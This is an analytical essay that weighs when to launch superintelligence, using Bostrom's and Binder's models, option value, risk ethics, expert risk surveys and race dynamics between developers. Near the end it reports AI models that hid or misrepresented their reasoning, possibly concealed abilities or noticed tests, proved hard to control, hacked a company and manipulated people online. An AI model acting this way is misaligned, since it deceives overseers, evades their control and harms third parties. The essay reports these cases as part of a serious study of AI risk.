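In all his models, Bostrom assumes that a successful launch rejuvenates everyone. A commenter on his paper asks what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the treatment. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours.

That is an extreme case, and treatments usually get cheaper. But averages can mislead in less extreme cases too. Suppose one person in ten gets 1,400 years and nobody else gains anything. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay that maximises average life expectancy is still less than three years. The nine in ten who get nothing would face a 15% risk of death at launch, and they should never agree to it. So the case for launching soon depends on how much reason people have to expect a share of the benefits, and they have less reason to expect one as governments and companies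 come to need people less.

The models also treat death as the worst possible result. Another commenter argues that powerful people with an AI that obeyed them might keep everyone else in servitude forever. A model that only adds up years would count 1,400 years under a ruler nobody could remove as a success. Bostrom could allow for this by giving such lives a low or negative quality, but in every version he calculates, life after a successful launch is at least as good as life today.

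## Future generations and the value of waiting

Bostrom's models cover only people now alive, which leaves out nearly everyone who might ever live. On the impersonal view, possible future people count too, and a launch that killed everybody would keep any of them from existing. Bostrom says the analysis of launch dates on this view "might never get done", but older papers, including one of Bostrom's own, supply much of the answer, which supports waiting considerably longer.

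### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an apparent argument for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If people settled it, with ten billion living around an average star, it would hold about 10²³ people at a time. Each century of delay would therefore mean about 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion per second.

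Extinction is a far greater loss than delay, because it eliminates humanity's whole future, while a delay removes only a small part at the start. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity's future would last one billion years, raising the chance of having it by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 1% of that time, or ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million. The 620 million people who would die during the wait still matter on this view, but vastly more people could live in the future it helps protect.

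This calculation depends on the future being very long. If a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% continued after superintelligence arrived, civilisation would last 1,000 years on average, and a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival would be worth only ten years of delay. According to *Summary*, Thorstad argues that a high continuing risk reduces the value of later centuries in this way. The ten-million-year figure therefore assumes that humanity will one day be almost perfectly safe. It also assumes that distant years count as much as near ones. Someone who discounts the future at 1% a year would value all of it the same as about 100 undiscounted years, and would accept only one year of delay for the same increase.

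### Is it good to create happy people?

Many people don't think the empty supercluster is a loss. A couple who decide against having a child haven't wronged that child, however happy it would have been. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that morality is about making people happy and is neutral about creating more happy people.

This view is natural but has awkward consequences. Nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to have a child who would live only in agony. Defenders of the view must then explain why a child's misery is a reason not to create it, but a child's happiness is no reason to create it. Large decisions also change who is born, because they change when people meet and have children. Bostrom accepts that on a person-affecting view, changing which future people exist gives no general moral reason to act. If a generation wrecked the climate of the year 2300, the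 people living then would otherwise never have existed, so the view implies that almost nobody was wronged, which few people can accept.

Even if each possible future life counted for only a millionth of a present one, 10²³ of them would outweigh everyone alive today by more than ten million to one. Some people conclude from this that the future matters enormously. Others reasonably distrust a method that lets hypothetical people outweigh real ones so easily.

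But the case for caution holds even if humanity never settles the supercluster. If Earth held ten billion people for another 10,000 years, and each lived for a century, a trillion people would live in that time. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would then be worth ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive today.

A different objection is that an AI takeover might not waste the future. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* makes the claim in its title, and a preference for humans over AI systems would be one such assumption. If AI systems could be happy, someone who cared only about total happiness would have no reason to share that preference. Nobody knows whether AI systems can be happy, or whether systems that had killed eight billion people would build anything worth having. Still, the objection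 shows that many supporters of delay want humanity to continue, which is different from wanting the most happiness.

### Launch when the risk is about 1%

For people now alive, the best moment to launch came from comparing their yearly chance of dying with the rate of safety progress. The same rule works for humanity's survival if the yearly chance of extinction replaces the death rate. Let *h* be the background risk without superintelligence and *s* the rate at which safety research lowers the AI risk. People should launch when

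AI risk = *h*/(*h* + *s*)

If *h* is 0.1% and *s* is 10%, this comes to about 1%. A risk that starts at 20% takes about 30 years to fall that far. In Bostrom's simplest model with waiting, the same starting risk and rate of safety progress led to a launch after eight months, when the risk was still about 19%.

The rule comes from a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom describes as minimalist. It makes some strong assumptions:

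- Developers can build superintelligence whenever they choose.
- If the system is aligned, humanity achieves its full potential and is never in danger again. If not, everyone dies.
- The only goal is to maximise the chance of the good outcome. Deaths and suffering along the way don't count, and all good outcomes are equally good.

The best wait depends on two rates that nobody has measured. These waits are for a starting risk of 20%. They treat a fall of 10% each year as a continuous rate of 10.5%, and a fall of 50% as a rate of 69%:

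| Background risk per year | AI risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 300 years | 51 years | 10 years |
| 0.1% | 79 years | 29 years | 7 years |
| 1% | None | 8 years | 4 years |

The figure of about 30 years is much less reliable than the finding that waiting too long does less harm than launching too soon. With a background risk of 0.1% and safety progress of 10%, launching at once gives humanity an 80% chance of the good outcome. Waiting ten years gives 92%, and waiting 30 years gives 96%. Waiting a century still gives 90%, about the same as waiting eight years. Waiting forever is the worst choice in this model, because the constant background risk eventually kills everyone.

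Binder also points out that most decision-makers care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch once the AI risk fell to 9%. Sharing a new safety technique could therefore backfire. If the technique cut the AI risk from 12% to 8%, this government would launch immediately instead of about three years later, and everyone else would lose the chance to use those years to persuade it not to launch.

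### Survival isn't enough

Binder's model treats every future with aligned superintelligence as a complete success. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, disputes this. MacAskill separates *surviving*, meaning avoiding extinction and similar catastrophes, from *flourishing*, meaning how good the future is if humanity survives.

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but a surviving society would be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. The future's expected value is then 8% of the best. Guaranteeing survival would raise the expected value to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making the surviving society as good as possible would instead raise the expected value to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving the surviving society from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of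 extinction.

A rich, peaceful society could still be only a tenth as good as it might be. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are happy, free and at peace with nature. Such a society could still own conscious digital beings and treat them as software. If it gave them votes instead, they could soon outnumber humans and run everything, which would be a disaster on some moral views but not on others. It could fill the world with blissful minds that had no friendships or knowledge, which would be wonderful if only experience matters but a terrible waste if friendship and knowledge matter too. It could also stay small, even though a galaxy of such societies might be billions of times more valuable.

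That last example depends on the view that creating happy people is good, so anyone who agrees with Narveson can dismiss much of the shortfall. Forethought's scoring by gambles also raises a problem. Scoring the common-sense utopia at 10% means that an 11% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the utopia for certain. Most people would choose the utopia, so they should score it much higher.

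MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is that it isn't clear anyone today can do much to improve the distant future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) offers some encouragement. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. People would have to aim at a good future in the same way, and they would need the time and freedom to change their minds about what it was. MacAskill wants society to reach what he calls "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can thrive and people make big decisions thoughtfully.

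If waiting helped people make better decisions about digital minds or the ownership of space, it could be worth more than Binder's model implies. But a delay wouldn't guarantee better decisions, since thirty years of war or dictatorship could leave worse people in charge of the launch.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

Some futures could be worse than no future. A permanent tyranny might torture its opponents for centuries, or a civilisation might run trillions of suffering digital minds because they did useful work. Philosophers call the danger of suffering on an astronomical scale an *s-risk*. Bostrom's 2003 argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, which he considers a modest assumption because people usually think the same of present lives.

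Most people don't want others to suffer for its own sake, which is a reason to expect good futures to be more likely than terrible ones. But people can also cause suffering while pursuing other goals. Farmers made chickens miserable because they wanted to produce cheap meat, not because they wanted the chickens to suffer. A larger and more powerful civilisation could cause more suffering as a by-product of what it wants.

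These outcomes change what counts as a safer plan. Score extinction at 0, a good future at 100 and a terrible one at −200:

| | Good future | Extinction | Terrible future | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 80% | 15% | 5% | 70 |
| Launch later | 85% | 5% | 10% | 65 |

Waiting could make extinction much less likely and still turn out worse than not waiting, if researchers used the extra time to make AI more obedient and a dictator then gained control of it. Safety research therefore has to include protection against misuse by the people who control AI.

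The result also depends on how much weight suffering gets. Someone who scored the terrible future at −2,000 would give launching now an expected value of −20, and would prefer extinction to taking that chance. That conclusion is hard to accept, but someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture may not be able to avoid it.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Delay can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make AI safer, as long as people learn something in the meantime. Option value is the value of delaying an irreversible choice to learn more first. For example, an oil company with a drilling licence may do better to wait and see how the oil price changes, even when drilling today would be profitable.

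In a simple example with two periods, the first period is worth 10 without AI and the second, which covers everything afterwards, is worth 90. Safe AI would double the value of each period in which people have it. Unsafe AI would kill everyone immediately, leaving a value of 0. There is a 60% chance that the AI is safe, and researchers can find out for certain whether it is during the first period.

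| | If the system is safe (60%) | If it is unsafe (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | 200 | 0 | 120 |
| Never | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wait, then decide | 190 | 100 | 154 |

Someone who saw only the first two rows would launch now, at a 40% risk of killing everyone. Waiting is better than either option. Compared with launching now, it loses 10 if the system turns out to be safe and saves 100 if it doesn't. The option value of waiting is 34, the difference between its expected value of 154 and the 120 expected from launching now. If the chance of safety were 40% rather than 60%, never launching would beat launching now by 100 to 80, and waiting would still be best at 136.

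Researchers can't be expected to reach certainty, so suppose their test gives the right answer four times out of five. If people launch only when the system passes, waiting is worth 136, still well above 120. But a system that passes would have a one-in-seven chance of killing everyone, so people would probably want to keep testing.

### Why better technology can call for slower adoption

Economists have applied this reasoning to AI that does great but limited damage. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy whose industries can each switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the industries that adopted it won't be able to switch back. One of their examples is schools that adopt chatbots and might be unable to drop them even after it became clear that the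 chatbots harmed learning.

An industry should switch once

extra output this year > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being stuck × everything the industry would then lose

Each year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming, so the estimated risk falls over time. In one illustration, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the industries using the new technology would then be unable to stop using it, and the yearly damage would be one to five times what those industries produce. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, hardly any industry should switch during the first 20 years. Adoption should then speed up, with the last industries switching after about 40 years.

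If the new technology grows by 3.8% instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The better technology should be adopted more slowly for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. And when growth is fast, the distant future is worth so much that getting stuck with a harmful technology matters far more than a few years' delay. But if the damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology sooner.

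The model's results depend heavily on several assumptions. It discounts the future at 4% a year, and the technology's growth has to stay below that rate. The 60-year result comes from a case where the two are only 0.2 percentage points apart, and the model can't handle the 10% growth that some people expect from AI. It also assumes that people learn at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology. If people find the problems by using it, they should try it early in a few places, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge. Extinction fits the model badly, because the model has half the industries switching back to the old technology, which would be impossible if everybody were dead. Decades without a catastrophe are also little evidence about a superintelligence that nobody has launched. The model is a better guide to putting AI into schools, banks and newspapers.

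In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt the most harmful uses first, because those uses can be profitable. Disinformation, for example, might be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the riskier uses, or keeping AI out of the most dangerous industries until it has a good record elsewhere. Gans finds that in many cases, making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them in advance. This makes sense when the company can afford to pay for the harm and courts still exist to enforce payment.

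### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Waiting has no option value if people learn nothing. In the two-period example, people who wait and then launch an untested system get 118, slightly less than the 120 they would get by launching it immediately. A pause would be like this if researchers lost their funding or couldn't get access to the models they need to study.

If people wait, a rival may also launch first, probably with less care. Suppose the rival's system has only a 50% chance of being safe. With the imperfect test, waiting is then worse than launching now if the rival has more than a 44% chance of launching first. Standard option theory predicts that investors will delay when uncertainty is extreme. Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses this kind of race to explain why the United States and China are both speeding up instead, despite acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe.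 When each fears that the other will get there first, keeping the choice open seems to be worth very little.

But each country's best reason for going ahead is that the other might. If each could check that the other had stopped, both would gain by waiting. Checking takes inspectors, records of where the chips are and officials who understand the technology, none of which a government can produce in a week. *Radical Optionality* argues for building this capacity now, because governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may be unable to act if they wait too long. This seems right, and people on either side of the debate about pausing could support it.

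Waiting becomes less attractive as the background risk rises. In the example with the imperfect test, going ahead now is better if the risk of extinction from other causes during the first period is more than about 13%, or roughly 0.7% a year if that period lasts 20 years. Bostrom worries that the years just before superintelligence could be unusually dangerous, because weaker AI could spread the ability to make biological weapons, put large numbers of autonomous drones in the air, or raise the stakes enough to start a major war. Pausing at that point might be a bad idea unless people also reduced those dangers.

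### Building the protection first

Besides going fast or stopping, people can change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002, Bostrom proposed speeding up technologies that protect people and slowing down those that endanger them, so that the protection is ready when the danger comes. This is now usually called differential technology development. Jones describes a similar conclusion from his earlier work, that as people get richer it may be best to slow growth or at least redirect research towards technologies that save lives.

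Engineered pandemics are a good example. Before AI makes it easy to design a dangerous virus, governments could monitor sewage for unfamiliar germs, improve the air in public buildings, stockpile good masks and require companies that make DNA to check what customers order. None of these measures requires superintelligence, and most would also help against ordinary flu.

It would also make waiting safer. If measures like these halved the background risk from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, people following Binder's rule would launch at an AI risk of 0.5% instead of 1%, after about 36 years instead of 29. Humanity's chance of the good outcome would rise from 96% to nearly 98%. Such measures therefore weaken one of the main arguments for building superintelligence soon, which is that people need it to save them from other dangers.

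The main doubt is whether anyone can tell the two kinds of technology apart. An AI that finds security holes in software helps both the engineers who fix them and the criminals who exploit them. Scientists trying to make a vaccine sometimes study how a virus could become more dangerous. Even alignment work is ambiguous, because the methods that taught chatbots to follow instructions made them safer but also much easier to sell, which brought in more money for building stronger ones.

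This is a serious problem when choosing AI research, but less of one for masks and clean air, which are of little use to an attacker. Slowing the dangerous technologies would need much the same cooperation between rivals as a pause, but a country could speed up the protective ones alone, since it benefits from better defences even if nobody else joins in.

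## Who may accept the risk, and how large it is

Bostrom's heart patient hears the odds from a surgeon and can refuse the operation. Almost none of the eight billion people who would share the danger of superintelligence have agreed to it, and they couldn't opt out, because an AI that killed everyone would kill the objectors too. Even if building superintelligence had a favourable expected value, that wouldn't by itself give a company the right to risk other people's lives, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient merely because the operation would probably help.

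### Vaccines, aeroplanes and superintelligence

Nobody can get permission for every risk they impose on others, though. Anyone who drives to the shops slightly endangers every pedestrian on the way. Philosophers have three main accounts of when people may impose such risks.

On the simplest account of acceptable risk, people should do whatever produces the highest total expected welfare. A vaccination programme that prevents 1,000 deaths and causes one easily meets this standard. So does air traffic, because the benefits to passengers far outweigh the tiny danger to people on the ground. But secretly testing a vaccine on 100 prisoners would also meet it if the test killed ten of them and saved thousands of other people, which is hard to accept.

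A second account requires that each person's own prospects improve. Suppose each child has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from a disease and a 1 in a million chance of dying from the vaccine. Vaccination improves every child's prospects, even those of a child it kills, since nobody can know in advance which child that will be. The secret test fails this requirement because it makes the prisoners' prospects worse. A child with a known allergy to the vaccine is entitled to an exemption.

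Air traffic is harder to justify this way. A farmer who never flies could still die under a falling aeroplane. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests judging risks together as a system, which is acceptable if it is fair and works to each person's advantage. The farmer also endangers other people by driving a tractor on the road, and may need medicine that arrives by air. This approach is sensible, but the verdict depends on what the system includes. An AI company could group superintelligence with electricity and antibiotics, and claim that technology as a whole has benefited everyone. But people already have electricity and antibiotics, so those benefits can't justify a new risk.

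The third account requires consent. If everyone had to agree, one person could close every airport by refusing, so most people settle for democratic consent. Elected governments license airlines and set vaccination rules, and opponents can campaign to change them. But Americans can't consent on behalf of Nigerians, children can't vote, and a majority could vote to put all the danger on a minority.

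Under the first account, whether launching superintelligence is acceptable depends entirely on the estimated risks and benefits. The second account requires it to be a good bet for each person, so a launch would be unacceptable if even one group, such as garment workers in Bangladesh, could expect no share of the benefits.

Requiring consent is more practical for launching a superintelligence than for air traffic. People impose ordinary risks on each other millions of times a day, and daily life would be impossible if everyone could veto them. Launching a superintelligence is a rare decision that takes years to prepare, so governments have time to ask voters about it. Voters wouldn't agree unanimously, but that isn't a good reason not to ask them.

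### Being careful with other people's lives

Some people would accept a gamble that others would refuse, even if they agreed about the odds and the value of each outcome. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argued that a rational person may give extra weight to a gamble's worst outcomes. For a gamble with one bad outcome and one good one,

risk-weighted value = *u*(bad) + *r*(*p*) × [*u*(good) − *u*(bad)]

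where *p* is the chance of the good outcome and *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) is just *p*, this is ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) is *p*², an 80% chance of the good outcome counts as only 64%.

This lowers the risk cutoff from 50% to 29% under *p*² if, as before, a successful AI future is worth 300 and a future without AI is worth 150. The same change lowers Jones's cutoff for an AI that speeds up growth and halves the death rate from 29% to about 16%. Bostrom's cutoff falls only from 97% to 83%, because 1,400 years of life is such a large gain.

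Buchak has also argued that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. A mountain guide leading strangers, for example, should take the safer path. By this standard, AI developers shouldn't rely on their own appetite for risk when deciding for everyone else.

But caution doesn't always favour preventing extinction. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has considered cases where some futures are worse than extinction. Suppose that, if humanity survives, there is an 80% chance of a good future worth 100 and a 20% chance of a terrible one worth −200. If extinction is worth 0, survival is better, because its expected value is 40. With the *p*² weighting, however, the value of survival is −200 + 0.64 × 300, or −8. A cautious planner who cared mainly about the far future would then prefer extinction. Hardly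 anyone would accept that conclusion, which is a serious problem for combining this kind of caution with a very large weight on future generations.

Risk-averse theories can also lead people to make plans that they will later abandon. Suppose ordinary research has a 50% chance of producing the future worth 300 without advanced AI. If it fails, people can build an AI with a 40% risk of extinction or settle for 150. With *p*², planning to build the AI if the research fails scores 192 and planning not to scores 187.5, so they plan to build it. But once the research fails, building the AI scores 108, and they can have 150 without any risk, so they change their minds, though they have learned nothing new about AI. Someone who used ordinary expected value would plan to build it and would still build it after the research failed.

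Buchak can reply that people reasonably care about the whole spread of possible outcomes, and that the spread changed when the research failed. This is a fair defence of an individual's preference for caution. It is less convincing for a policy that has to last for years, because the theory favours a plan its followers can foresee abandoning.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

For years, the most quoted estimate of the danger came from a 2023 survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

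A planner who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean, which is three times the median. But a few very high answers can raise a mean, and people tend to give round numbers for small probabilities they cannot calculate.

About 68% of the researchers also thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

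Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises headlines that reported the result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, so the chance of extinction alone should be lower. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, defends the result. Each respondent answered one of several versions of the question, and the median answer was 5% for every version but one, where it was 10%. The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of wording, but AI researchers could still be bad at forecasting.

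In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for specialists. The institute later compared the two groups' forecasts on 38 short-term questions. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they performed about equally well, so the results give no reason to prefer either estimate.

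All these figures predate the AI of 2026. The newer studies mostly ask about smaller disasters:

- In late 2025, 272 experts took part in three rounds of questions for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With practical safety measures, five risks stayed above 10%, including cyberattacks and the centralisation of power.
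- In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts and superforecasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that both groups thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050.

Neither result estimates the risk of extinction. The first study counted financial losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, a threshold that Hurricane Katrina exceeded.

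There is less recent evidence about good outcomes. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute says its panel's expectations of AI's impact rose in the nine months to spring 2026, but a larger impact could be better or worse.

Some of the people closest to the technology give much higher figures than the 2023 median. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilisational catastrophe at 10–25%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). These people have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, but people who fear AI are also more likely to choose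 careers in AI safety.

The estimates fall on both sides of the cutoffs calculated earlier. A 5% risk is close to Jones's cutoff for faster growth alone when γ is 2, and well below the cutoff when AI also halves the death rate. It is about five times the risk at which people in Binder's model would launch AI for the sake of humanity's survival. A 16% risk is clearly too high to accept for growth alone, but a planner who counted only people now alive might still accept it. The superforecasters' 0.38% is below nearly all the cutoffs. A person can therefore justify almost any policy by choosing both the estimate and the cutoff.

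### Low risk, for now

Companies have evidence about their own models that survey respondents lack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely in the models it covered. It listed as limitations that the models might be hiding abilities, or noticing tests more often than the company believed.

METR reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Limited capability will stop being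 a reason for reassurance as models improve.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. METR had much more access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which again found that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

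Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) explains that companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safe or only taught them to pass. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish their evidence so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions. This would also make consent to the risk more meaningful, just as a patient's consent to surgery is informed only if the surgeon shares the test results.

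Later that month, Axios published a more alarming account, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cites more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want companies to stop training new models.

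OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more likely to talk to reporters, so the story can't show how common these fears are. But it does suggest that the low risk METR found in July's models may not apply to the newest ones.

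### What the public wants, and who decides

In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). In another American poll, taken after the warnings of September 2026, about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk of this (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026).

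Americans also seem willing to accept slower AI development. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the government to put speed first.

Opinion varies widely between countries. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries about the growing use of AI. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned. About half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Pew didn't ask about speed, so its results are only a rough guide to whether people elsewhere would support a slowdown.

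Many people who worry about AI use it anyway. In the YouGov poll, 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. But using a chatbot to draft an email doesn't mean consenting to superintelligence, and giving up chatbots wouldn't protect users from what the companies build next.

More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

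In practice, a few companies decide how fast to develop AI, under pressure from their investors and a handful of governments. The American government has shown that it can shut off a model, but most countries have no comparable power over a company based in California. Anthropic's shares now trade on the Nasdaq, so its managers also answer to shareholders. Employees have some influence because they can resign. The public might never learn that a company had lost control of its systems, as Benton (2026) points out in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, and would then be unable to vote against the danger.

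### Why everyone might race

Having several developers is dangerous even if they don't compete. Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance of concluding that a dangerous system is safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will launch one. Bostrom and two colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic developer decides for everyone.

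Competition makes it worse. Imagine two developers competing for a prize worth 100. If either races, there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them 200. If both wait for better safety research, the chance is 5%. Two developers who make the same choice are equally likely to win, but one who races alone always gets the prize if there is no catastrophe. These are the expected results for the first developer:

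| | The other waits | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| First developer waits | 37.5 | −60 |
| First developer races | 10 | −25 |

Both developers do much better if both wait. But if one is sure that the other will race, racing is better by 35, even if the loss from the catastrophe is 2,000 instead of 200. That developer faces the same 30% risk either way, so the size of the loss does not affect the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this the cancellation effect.

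The size of the disaster does matter when a developer is unsure what its rival will do. In the example, racing is the better choice only if the rival is more than 44% likely to race. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, that threshold rises to 87%. So fear of a disaster can keep both developers from racing as long as they have some trust in each other, which inspections could provide. *Strategic Preemption* describes an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is similarly stable if the danger is large enough, but argues that the danger no longer sustains restraint once a race has begun.

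*Strategic Preemption* also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face and Anthropic's models manipulated people online. But ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts Amodei's calls for a slower pace with METR's finding that Anthropic's speed had doubled.

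Amodei defends staying at the front as a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that safer development is possible and so raises standards for the whole industry. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply, which lists costly decisions such as delaying the Mythos model. Critics point out that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risks are under control. Amodei says the company needed flexibility.

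Such promises are hard to keep partly because a developer that waits while its rival races gets the worst result in the table, −60. A promise to wait only if the others do is much less risky, but Benton warns that companies making one together could now face prosecution under competition law. Governments could remove that obstacle by exempting safety agreements.

They could also make winning less important. If the winner had to give the loser half the prize, racing would never be better than waiting in the example, whatever the other developer did. Companies could arrange this by exchanging shares or paying part of their profits into a common fund. It would be much harder for the United States and China, because neither could easily hand over half of a military advantage.
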